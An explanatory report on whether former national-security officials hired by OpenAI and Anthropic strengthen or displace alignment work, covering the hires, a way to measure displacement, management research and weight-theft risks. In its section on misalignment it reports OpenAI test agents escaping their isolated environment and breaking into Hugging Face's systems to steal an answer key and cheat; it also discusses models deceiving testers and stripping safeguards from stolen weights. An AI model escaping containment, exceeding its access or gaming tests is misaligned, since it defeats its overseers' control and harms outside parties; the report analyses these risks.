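# Whether national security veterans strengthen or crowd out alignment work inside AI labs

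## The security veterans at AI labs and the risks they were hired to handle

Since 2024, the companies building the most capable AI systems, especially OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have brought in former generals, intelligence officers, FBI agents and White House security officials as directors, security chiefs, policy heads and advisers. Supporters say these people bring a rigor the labs lacked in dealing with spies, hackers and hostile states. Critics say they draw the labs toward rivalry with China and toward government business, and away from the problem of AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

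In this report, a security veteran is a former intelligence, military, law-enforcement or national security policy official who now works for, advises or helps govern an AI lab. Alignment work means research, testing and decisions meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Security work means protecting a lab from theft, spying and intrusion, and preventing misuse of its models.

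### Four risks

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system. For example, a criminal might get a model to find a weak point in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. The model does just what the criminal asks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the abilities that help defenders can also help malicious actors steal credentials, exploit vulnerabilities and speed up attacks. The other standard example of misuse is using a model to help develop a biological weapon.

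Another risk is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If an engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service smuggled out the weights, the service would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI's staff attachments containing malware, which could have taken screenshots and extracted data. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails. The group was after data on employees' machines, but access to those machines could be a first step toward stealing weights.

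Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those intended, without an attacker causing it to. In one example from 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. State attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents broke in to steal an answer key and cheat on the test.

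Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. The Hugging Face episode did not reach that point, although OpenAI learned of its agent's escape only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI. It would have counted as loss of control if the agent had copied itself onto computers around the world and OpenAI had been unable to stop the copies from running.

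A career in intelligence or defense prepares people well to handle misuse and theft. Both involve a human adversary with motives, a budget and habits, and studying such people is a large part of the work at an agency like the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects government networks. Misalignment arises from how training shapes a model, not from a human adversary, and machine-learning researchers know the most about its causes.

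Security and alignment work partly overlap. Counterintelligence officers watch trusted colleagues for signs of betrayal, and an AI agent with access to a lab's own systems is in some respects in a similar position of trust. Two of Anthropic's advisers ran the agency responsible for preventing both the accidental detonation and the theft of American nuclear weapons. Such experience probably helps more with containing a misaligned system than with building an aligned one.

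### Who joined, and when

The veterans' posts fall into three kinds. People in protective roles guard the lab against theft, intrusion and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage the lab's work. People in governing roles sit on a board or a trust. People in outward-facing roles handle policy and government business, or advise on them. Labs usually announce new directors and trustees, but policy staff are often first listed publicly in a conference program, so for some of them public records show only that they had started by a certain date.

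| Name | Former post | Post at the lab | Date | Kind of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, head of national security policy and partnerships | Joined early 2024 | Outward-facing |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command | OpenAI, board of directors | 13 June 2024 | Governing |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, nearly 24 years | OpenAI, global head of corporate security | August 2025 | Protective |
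| Sasha Baker | Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | OpenAI, head of national security policy (earlier senior advisor) | In post by April 2026 | Outward-facing |
| Caroline Zier | Deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense | OpenAI, lead for national security strategic initiatives | In post by November 2026 | Outward-facing |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, senior counselor for national security modernization | 2 November 2026 | Outward-facing |
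| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security, White House National Security Council | Anthropic, head of national security policy | Between January and July 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department, Defense Policy Board | Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust; also advisory council | June 2025; council 27 August 2025 | Governing |
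| James Baker | Director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment | Anthropic, strategist-in-residence | May 2026 | Outward-facing |
| Roy Blunt | US senator, member of the intelligence committee | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy Director of the CIA | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Christopher Fonzone | General Counsel, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
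| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Josh Hodges | National security advisor to the Speaker of the House | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
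| Mike Kuiken | National security advisor to the Senate majority leader | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Dave Luber | Director of Cybersecurity at the NSA | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |
| Jon Tester | US senator, chairman of the defense spending subcommittee | Anthropic, advisory council | 27 August 2025 | Outward-facing |

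The two governing seats come closest to alignment decisions. When OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment to its board, it described securing its model weights as central to its mission and put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) had announced the committee two weeks earlier, on 28 May, to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all its projects. Fontaine, who also heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined Anthropic's governing trust, which selects members of the company's board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said it chose him because AI and geopolitical risk increasingly overlap. TechCrunch's *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* reports that the appointment came a day after the company announced models for US national security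 customers.

Mahairas is the only person in the table with a plainly protective job, but others whose names are not public do similar work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired people from American intelligence agencies to guard against threats from its own employees. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who then founded a security company, joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. Some protective work guards the government's secrets rather than the lab's. In an advertisement for an industrial security post, OpenAI asks for a top-secret clearance and expert knowledge of the federal rules for contractors that hold classified material.

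Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has the job that bears most directly on weight theft. He took the post in October 2024 after a decade at Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, rather than coming from government (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). The former officials therefore cannot take all the credit for any improvement in OpenAI's defenses since then.

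Sixteen of the nineteen people in the table have outward-facing jobs. Mulligan said in UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) that she spends her days on agreements with the Defense Department and guardrails on how customers use the technology. She had previously worked in government for more than 15 years, including time in the intelligence community and at the Justice Department, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*.

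Caroline Zier's title overlaps with Sasha Baker's. Dartmouth's Dickey Center's *Sasha Baker '05* describes Baker as a senior advisor, while Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) calls her head of national security policy. Zier joined OpenAI with more than 15 years of experience in defense policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Driscoll holds a newly created post at OpenAI, advising on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, with a focus on US allies.

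Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026). At the White House from 2021 to 2025, he coordinated strategy for technology competition with China and led policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. According to an Anthropic job advertisement, the head of national security policy concentrates on "external engagements" and strategic positioning while a deputy runs the team. The Daily Beast reported his hiring along with an advisory role for Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI. The advisory council belongs in the same group because Anthropic (2025) set it up mainly to find government applications and deepen public partnerships.

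James Baker fits the pattern least well, because his work is closer to research than to sales or lobbying. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he leads analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He also holds a fellowship, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker*.

The count is lopsided partly because outward-facing staff are more visible. They speak at conferences as part of their jobs, while a former CIA officer who screens job applicants has good reason to stay anonymous. The table therefore doesn't show how many veterans do each kind of work. But none of the people named in it holds a post in alignment research, so any effect they have on that research must come through decisions, budgets, priorities or security practice.

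AI labs were recruiting national security veterans before 2024. OpenAI put Will Hurd, a former congressman who had earlier served in the CIA, on its board in May 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). By December 2023, Michael Sellitto, a former White House director for cybersecurity policy, was Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security (SCAI, *Michael Sellitto*, 2023).

Other labs have fewer counterparts. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials who move into industry, counted 22 former Biden administration officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The nine at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. One of them, Alicia Romano, had advised the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology and now works on Meta's public policy. These totals are a poor measure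 of security veterans because they include people from the Commerce Department and the Treasury and exclude anyone who served only under another president, such as Driscoll.

No comparable current appointment is publicly known at Google DeepMind or xAI (now SpaceXAI), and the Revolving Door Project names nobody at either, so the argument about security veterans is in practice about OpenAI and Anthropic.

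### The case on each side

The case for the veterans starts with how unprepared the labs were. Fortune (2024) recounted that a hacker, apparently with no link to a foreign government, got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details of its technology. The company told its employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. Mulligan said on a July 2025 panel, published as Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), that when she arrived at OpenAI she was the first person there with any national security background, with perhaps one exception. Gifted researchers with no practice defending against intelligence services were guarding technology that those services want.

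Weight theft would also undo alignment work directly, because the developer cannot monitor, correct or switch off a stolen copy. On this view, security is a condition of alignment, and people who have practiced it professionally make alignment work more valuable. Mulligan described another benefit. Government had no routine way to examine frontier models before release, she said, and people like her and Chhabra inside the companies were the ones who insisted on talking to the national security community.

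Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the best-known proponent of the favorable view. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, he called Nakasone a "huge get" and said nobody in the security community was more respected. He cited cybersecurity, election security and a realistic view of China, but not misalignment. His praise therefore supports the claim that veterans improve security, but leaves open whether better security helps alignment beyond preventing theft of the model weights.

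The opposing thesis is that the veterans crowd out alignment work, leaving it smaller or weaker than it would have been without them. This could happen even if they are good at their jobs. A lab's leaders have limited time, its safety staff have limited computing power, and people tend to prioritize the dangers they know. To someone trained to counter hostile states, the worst outcome is that an adversary develops powerful AI first. The natural response is to move faster, which leaves less time to find out whether a new model is aligned. Misalignment has no enemy behind it, so it could receive less attention without anyone having decided that it should. Both theses could be true at once if a lab guarded its weights better but studied its models' behavior less.

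Prominent critics who argue exactly this are hard to find. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded to Nakasone's appointment with "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024), but his complaint was about trusting a company with a former spy chief on its board. The Revolving Door Project objects to lax regulation and lucrative contracts. In an interview for *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, interpreted Driscoll's appointment as a way to strengthen OpenAI's business with government agencies.

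Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety work, accused the company of putting speed before safety. Axios was already reporting that criticism on the day Nakasone joined, so Nakasone cannot have caused what Leike complained of.

The veterans' own remarks give the critics better material. On the Aspen panel, Mulligan said that over her year and a half at OpenAI, her conversations about AI had shifted from "talking about risk all the time, which is pretty much all we did" to what happens if the opportunities are wasted. She thought the new balance was closer to right. Chhabra told the same audience that "we are in a competition with China for AI dominance" and endorsed the Trump administration's pursuit of it. These remarks fit the crowding-out thesis well, but they are weak evidence that the veterans caused any shift away from alignment work. Mulligan was describing conversations,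 not OpenAI's research budget, and a new president with a different view of AI took office during the same period.

Not all the veterans talk this way. In an interview about AI's effects on national security, Pentagon strategist James Baker told Defense One that "we aren't spending enough time thinking about the implications of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve themselves far faster than their creators expect. Many alignment researchers would consider that one of the more likely routes to loss of control.

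## What it would mean to strengthen or crowd out alignment work

Remarks like Mulligan's and Baker's show what some veterans care about, but a lab can hire people with alarming or reassuring opinions without changing what it does. Claiming that veterans strengthen or crowd out alignment work means comparing the real lab with a hypothetical one that has the same models, customers and rivals but never hired them. Nobody can observe the hypothetical lab, so counting alignment researchers before and after veterans join can't settle the question.

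### Four possibilities

Hiring national security veterans could help alignment work, displace it, or have no effect on it. A lab could also hire them as part of a shift away from alignment that had already begun. Alignment work would then shrink as the veterans arrived, but dismissing them would not restore it.

Strengthening alignment work would look different from crowding it out in five areas. Staff and compute (the processing time that experiments need) are the main inputs to alignment work. A lab's safety framework is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Release decisions determine whether worrying test results have consequences. Outside access is what a lab lets independent evaluators see, such as METR or Apollo Research, which test its models or review its safety claims.

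| | Help | Displacement | No effect | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The lab hires alignment researchers it would not otherwise have hired | New posts go to security and policy, and alignment researchers leave over the veterans' priorities | Alignment hiring follows the plans made before the veterans came | Alignment researchers were already leaving |
| Compute | Better-guarded machines let researchers experiment on the strongest models | Security and government projects take machine time from alignment experiments | Alignment's share moves as it did before | Alignment's share was already falling, and keeps falling at the same rate |
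| Safety framework | Rules on misalignment gain the fixed thresholds and drills common in security | Rules on theft and misuse tighten while rules on misalignment stay vague or loosen | Other staff write the rules and would have written the same ones | The lab had begun to loosen its rules under commercial pressure |
| Release decisions | Veterans press for delay when tests find deception | Veterans press for release to stay ahead of China | The lab releases the same models on the same dates | The lab was already cutting its testing time |
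| Outside access | Vetting and secure rooms let evaluators see more | Secrecy rules keep evaluators out | The terms for evaluators stay the same | The lab had already narrowed access to protect trade secrets |

Some evidence fits all four columns. A lab that tightens its rules on weight theft after hiring a former NSA director might be helping alignment, neglecting it, or doing what it had planned anyway. Better evidence would be how the same revision changed the rules on misalignment, if at all, and who drafted them.

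Timing is the most useful evidence for telling whether hiring veterans displaced alignment work or was a symptom of its decline. If alignment researchers began leaving a year before the first veteran arrived, the veterans did not start the departures. Departures that began only a few weeks before are much weaker evidence, because companies often reorganize in anticipation of a senior hire.

The possibilities can also occur together. Veterans might improve a lab's rules while their projects use up its compute. A lab might hire veterans because its leaders already wanted government business, and the veterans might then push it to pursue more of that business than it otherwise would have. Only that increase would count as displacement.

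### Measuring displacement

Crowding out can be written as a subtraction:

**Displacement = alignment work without the hires − alignment work with them**

A positive result means the hires crowded out alignment work, and a negative result means they helped. A result of zero could mean either that the hires had no effect or that they were a symptom of something else.

The usual statistics can easily be misleading. Suppose a lab has a safety budget of 100 units, with 60 for alignment and 40 for security. It then hires several security veterans. Two years later the budget is 160, with 70 for alignment and 90 for security.

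A critic could correctly point out that alignment's share has dropped from 60% to 44%, and a supporter could correctly reply that alignment has 10 more units than before. Neither comparison measures displacement, which is the difference between the units alignment would have had without the veterans and the 70 it has now. If it would have had 80, displacement is 80 − 70 = 10.

The figure of 80 is the weak point because it is an estimate. The same accounts support opposite conclusions, depending on why the budget grew. If the budget would have grown to 160 anyway and the lab would have kept its old 60% share for alignment, alignment would have received 96 units, and displacement is 26. If the veterans instead brought in the government contracts that paid for the growth, and the budget would otherwise have stayed at 100, alignment would have stayed at 60 units. Displacement is then −10, which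 means the veterans helped.

Spending is also a poor measure of what researchers achieve. Veterans could make the same amount of alignment work more useful, for instance by securing a lab's machines well enough that its leaders let more researchers study the most capable model. They could also make it less useful by splitting researchers into groups that can't share their work and so repeat each other's mistakes.

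Suppose a unit has a usefulness of 1 without the veterans, and keep the estimate of 80 units. If the veterans raise usefulness to 1.2, the 70 units are equivalent to 84. Displacement is then 80 − 84 = −4, so alignment gains despite the smaller budget. If usefulness falls to 0.9, the 70 units are equivalent to only 63, and displacement grows from 10 to 17. The veterans would have to make alignment work about 14% more useful to make up for the money it lost (80 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.14).

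No lab publishes accounts that would let an outsider fill in these numbers. Even a lab's own accountants would have trouble with some of them, because some work, such as software that watches AI agents for unauthorized behavior, serves both alignment and security. If a lab moved a monitoring team with a budget of 10 units from its alignment department to its security department, its alignment budget would fall by 10 units even though the same people kept doing the same work.

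### Hard cases

A lab can keep every spy away from a model's weights and still have a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Better security would not make that model any less misaligned, so it counts as strengthening alignment work only to the extent that it makes that work more useful, in this case by keeping every copy of the model within the researchers' reach. Defenses against intruders may do little to keep the model from getting out. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, started inside OpenAI's own test environment.

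In another case, a retired general on a lab's safety committee blocks a release because tests show that the model deceives its testers. This is alignment work because the definition covers decisions as well as research, and it depends on what people do rather than where they used to work.

The hire helped only if the general cast the deciding vote or persuaded the others. If the rest of the committee would have blocked the release anyway, displacement is zero. The reason for the vote matters too. If the general had blocked the same model because criminals could use it to write malware, the decision would have been security work. Alignment researchers might have gained some extra weeks with the model, but we would learn little about how the general would vote on a deceptive model that was useless to criminals.

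The hardest case is an insider-risk officer who bars researchers from sharing their results. The alignment team keeps its staff, budget and compute, so its measured inputs stay the same. But colleagues can no longer check the team's findings or build on them, so the usefulness of its work falls, as in the example with 0.9.

When a security officer bans publication, the harm to alignment work depends on what the officer withholds. A description of how a model hid its intentions during a test could help researchers everywhere look for the same behavior. Working code that removes a model's safeguards is less useful to them and more useful to an attacker. A ban could help alignment work if it prevented a leak that would have led managers to shut the project down. Some of the harm would also fall on universities and rival labs, so an estimate confined to one lab would miss it. Companies with no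 former spies on staff also keep research secret, so the fair test is whether an officer without an intelligence background would have withheld the same work.

### What is known about leaders' backgrounds

The case for crowding out depends on the assumption that people carry the habits of one career into the next. Management researchers have studied that assumption for decades, mostly in large American companies. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds partially predict a company's strategic choices and performance.

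According to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, their reasoning starts from the fact that a big decision involves more information than anyone can absorb, so executives filter it through their experience. They look at only part of the situation, take in only some of what they see, and interpret it in terms they already know. A former counterintelligence officer who learned that a model had copied files out of a test environment might first ask who had instructed it to do so.

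Managers' backgrounds matter more where they have more freedom to act. Newcastle University cites a finding that the characteristics of top management teams had more influence on strategic change in the computer industry than in the natural gas industry. *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries* (Abrahamson and Hambrick, 1997) analyzed the wording of letters to shareholders in 14 industries and found that companies in the same industry differed more in what they paid attention to when managers had more latitude. An AI lab has a new product and few settled ways of doing business, so it is probably more like a computer company than a gas company. Pressure also increases the influence of background, because overworked executives fall back on what they know.

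A career is only a rough guide to what someone thinks, however. Hambrick and Mason conceded, in a passage quoted in *How influential is experience*, that studying backgrounds bypasses "some important but complex psychological issues". *Determinants of executive beliefs* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and colleagues, 1999) found that executives' beliefs were better explained by their colleagues than by their own career experience. A veteran may therefore come to think like their colleagues at the lab. Mulligan's shift from talking about risk to talking about opportunity may reflect OpenAI's influence on her more than hers on OpenAI.

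#### Attention inside a company

The crowding-out argument relies on attention being scarce, and *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) gives it some support. Ocasio argued that decision-makers act on the issues they focus on, and that focusing on some issues makes them less likely to notice or act on others. For example, a chief executive who spends an hour a day on Chinese hackers has less time for alignment.

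But Ocasio also described attention as spread across a company's many meetings, reports and departments. A new security chief adds working hours and may take over break-ins that researchers had been handling themselves. Attention is scarce for the few people at the top who make all the important decisions, but it is much less clear that it is scarce for the company as a whole, which can hire more people. Crowding out is therefore most plausible where veterans compete for the time of a chief executive or a board.

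Ocasio also thought that what people attend to depends more on their situation than on their personal characteristics. He drew on field experiments in which Robert Cialdini and colleagues watched whether people dropped litter. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. By the same logic, a former NSA director on a safety committee will think about deception if the papers for the meeting contain test results on deception. If the papers contain only reports on attempted break-ins, even an alignment researcher might spend the meeting on those.

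Whoever sets the agenda therefore matters more than either side of the debate usually allows. Ocasio distinguished people who merely take part in a decision from "players", who have enough independent influence to shape what others decide. Active directors and consultants can be players, while some committee members may have little influence over the committee's decisions. So a member of Anthropic's advisory council could have a lot of influence or none. Evidence of influence would be a new item on the board's agenda, a new regular report, or a changed decision traceable to the adviser.

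#### Chief executives who served

The economists Benmelech and Frydman studied chief executives who had served in the military. Simply comparing them with other chief executives would have been misleading, because cautious or dutiful people might be more likely to enlist. The economists therefore used differences in the likelihood of serving that did not depend on the executives' character, such as those that arise when a draft takes far more people from some birth years than from others.

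"Military CEOs" found that chief executives who had served in the military invested less, were less likely to be involved in corporate fraud, and performed better when their industries were in decline. If security veterans behaved the same way, they would not fit well with the critics' picture of people who push a lab to race ahead.

The comparison is loose. None of the known veterans at OpenAI or Anthropic is the chief executive. Many were civilian lawyers, policy officials or legislators, and those who served in uniform often made a career of it, which differs from serving for a few years when young. Lower investment at an AI lab could also mean either fewer giant training runs, which would give researchers more time to study existing models, or less alignment research.

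#### Directors and advisers

The same professional background can even have opposite effects in different posts. *Corporate Elites and Corporate Strategy* (Jensen and Zajac, 2004) followed a sample of 200 Fortune 500 companies from 1985 to 1995 to see whether people with careers in finance favored buying other companies. Companies whose chief executive came from finance spent about $103 million a year more on acquisitions than other companies. Each additional finance person among the other directors was associated with about $53 million less. If the researchers had grouped everyone together, they would have concluded that each finance person reduced acquisition spending by about $40 million.

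The estimate for chief executives is imprecise, and it is statistically significant by the usual standard only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. The estimate for the other directors is firmer. Jensen and Zajac studied finance rather than military careers, so their numbers do not carry over to AI labs. Their warning still applies, though, so nobody can assume that a general on a board will have the same effect as a general in charge.

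Research on directors with military backgrounds is closer to Nakasone's case. *The role of military directors in holding the CEO accountable* (Pavićević and Keil, 2025) found that boards with such directors were more likely to dismiss the chief executive when the company performed poorly. Pavićević and Keil attribute this to a belief, instilled by military service, that people must answer for their results. They studied 865 American manufacturing companies from 2010 to 2020 and interviewed more than 30 directors (*How Boards Can Increase CEO Accountability*). About a quarter of the boards had at least one military director.

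Military directors had less influence on CEO dismissals when the CEO also chaired the board, and more when they sat on the committee that nominates directors, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Looking to Improve CEO Accountability*.

This is the best evidence that a general on a safety committee could help, since a director willing to fire a failing chief executive might also be willing to stop a release. But every director can see poor performance in profits and share prices, while misalignment may not show up unless researchers design the right test, and a misaligned model could still sell very well. A director's willingness to hold executives accountable therefore helps only after someone has defined failure and measured it.

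Other studies of military directors disagree about whether they make good watchdogs:

- Cai, Hasan and colleagues (2021), in *Military Directors, Governance and Firm Behavior*, associated independent military directors with less excessive pay for chief executives and less manipulation of reported earnings.
- *Military veterans on the board and executive compensation* reports nearly the opposite on pay: boards with a larger proportion of such directors tended to award chief executives more.
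- Li and Rainville, in *Do Military Independent Directors Improve Firm Performance?*, found that companies with these directors tended to perform poorly and spent less on research and development.
- Ramsey and Li (2024), in *Military independent directors and merger activity*, found fewer and smaller mergers, mainly where the chief executive was weak, and concluded that the directors had not improved oversight.

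In the pay study, more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with military service, which may help explain the disagreement. A secure chief executive might choose a general for prestige and expect little trouble. The general's later silence would then result from how the company picked its directors, not from military training.

Generals on boards are also not very unusual. In 2024, 8.8% of S&P 500 companies had at least one retired general or admiral as a director, up from 7.2% in 2019, according to KPMG's *From military service to board service* (2024). OpenAI's choice of Nakasone therefore did not by itself show that the company had changed course.

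The studies measured chief executives and board members, but most of the known veterans at the labs are policy heads and advisers. The evidence therefore applies most directly to Nakasone, who is a director, less to Fontaine, who is a trustee, and least to the policy heads and advisers. In a parallel case, Boeing made Admiral Kirkland Donald special adviser to its board's aerospace safety committee in early 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Pavićević and Keil present the appointment as a sign of commitment to accountability, but they do not measure what the admiral changed.

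### Other causes of the same changes

Companies often choose executives who are likely to carry out a strategy the board already wants, and outsiders then credit or blame the new executive for it. Newcastle University lists this problem among the main criticisms of research on leaders' backgrounds. The symptom explanation is a specific case of it. At the AI labs, at least four other developments could have both changed alignment work and brought in veterans.

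When a lab's revenue is growing fast, it can spend more on everything, so its alignment budget will tend to rise after almost any hire. Supporters of hiring veterans could wrongly credit them with that increase. Growth also brings customers who want reliable products and protection for their data. Work for those customers can reduce alignment's share of the budget, and critics could wrongly blame the veterans for that.

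A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to reassure investors about theft, leaks and lawsuits, and well-known directors and experienced security chiefs help with that. Its lawyers may also want tighter control over what employees publish. A stock listing could therefore cause a lab to bring in generals and its researchers to publish less in the same year.

**Government demand.** Agencies that buy AI for classified work need suppliers whose staff have security clearances and understand procurement. Anthropic, for example, had already decided to serve national security customers when it announced Fontaine's appointment. National security contracts use engineers' time and computing power whether or not a former official manages them. A change of president can also alter what the government asks of every lab at once.

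Labs need more people to prevent misuse as models get better at hacking, and more people to check alignment as models act for longer without supervision. This growing need could hide displacement. Alignment work might grow every year after the veterans arrived and still fall short of what it would have been without them, as in the example where it reached 70 units instead of 80.

One way to allow for these causes is to compare labs that hired veterans with labs that did not. If alignment work weakened equally at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, where no comparable appointment is publicly known, the veterans probably would not be the cause. But there are only a handful of leading labs, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Google DeepMind belongs to a company that has been publicly traded since 2004 and had a large security department long before the current AI boom.

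Direct records of particular decisions would be more convincing. Minutes might show that a former official asked for a release to go ahead despite researchers' objections, or that one insisted on another month of testing. A departing researcher might say who cut a project and what reason they gave. One such record would show that a veteran had influenced alignment work, but it would take several to show that veterans usually strengthened it or usually crowded it out.

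## Protecting model weights from theft

Outsiders have no minutes showing what the security veterans changed. On weight theft, though, their supporters have an argument that outsiders can at least partly check. In its strongest form it runs:

1. A stolen model escapes every safeguard its maker applied.
2. Hostile states are trying to steal models.
3. Labs built by researchers lacked the skill to stop them.
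4. Security veterans supply that skill.
5. So the veterans protect the conditions under which alignment work can matter.

If this is right, a former FBI agent could help alignment work without ever thinking about misalignment.

### What a thief would get

Some of a lab's safeguards run on its own servers, such as classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids these safeguards. Labs also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but a thief can train the refusals away with far less computing power than it took to build the model.

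Two of Anthropic's models show how much can depend on keeping weights secure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's document. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with broader classifiers and limited Mythos 5 to invited organizations because of its hacking ability. Anyone who stole one model's weights would have both models. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

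Nor could the developer repair the thief's copy if its researchers later discovered that the model lied to users in certain situations.

Even if a lab secures its weights, a rival can still copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the first model's answers. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities this way. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator clearly better at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. The imitator is usually weaker than the original, but like a stolen copy, it lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as it closes off distillation.

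### Spies at the labs

There is good evidence that states spy on AI companies, although most of it concerns people and conversations rather than weights. The Financial Times investigation that Constantin summarized, published on 24 November 2026, described new physical defenses as well as the recruits from the CIA and the FBI. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta requires even senior vice-presidents to get approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

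In the filing it made with American regulators before listing its shares that month, Anthropic said it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic presented the false applications as something that had happened. Some of the applicants may not have been spies seeking its models. North Korea, for example, has placed workers at many Western companies under false names, often mainly to earn their salaries.

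A month earlier, the FBI had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was a $14 Chinese-made circuit board, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026). The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

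RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A lab can lock up its model weights as a single file, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Unlike with weights, a spy can learn some of them from a microphone recording, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A state that gathered enough of them could train its own powerful model, and the original lab's alignment researchers would have no say in how that model behaved.

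None of these cases involved stolen weights, and not all of them point to China. The Financial Times investigation also covered a Russian whom prosecutors charged with stalking Palantir employees. The evidence that states want the labs' secrets is stronger than the evidence that they have come close to taking a whole model.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023, which is good evidence that the company's defenses were weak. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where they are much harder to guard than in a data center.

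But Leopold Aschenbrenner saw this weakness at OpenAI without having had a career in intelligence. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its weights and key algorithmic secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

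Aschenbrenner gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he first showed the memo to colleagues, then sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. When OpenAI dismissed him, it accused him of leaking. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He said the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

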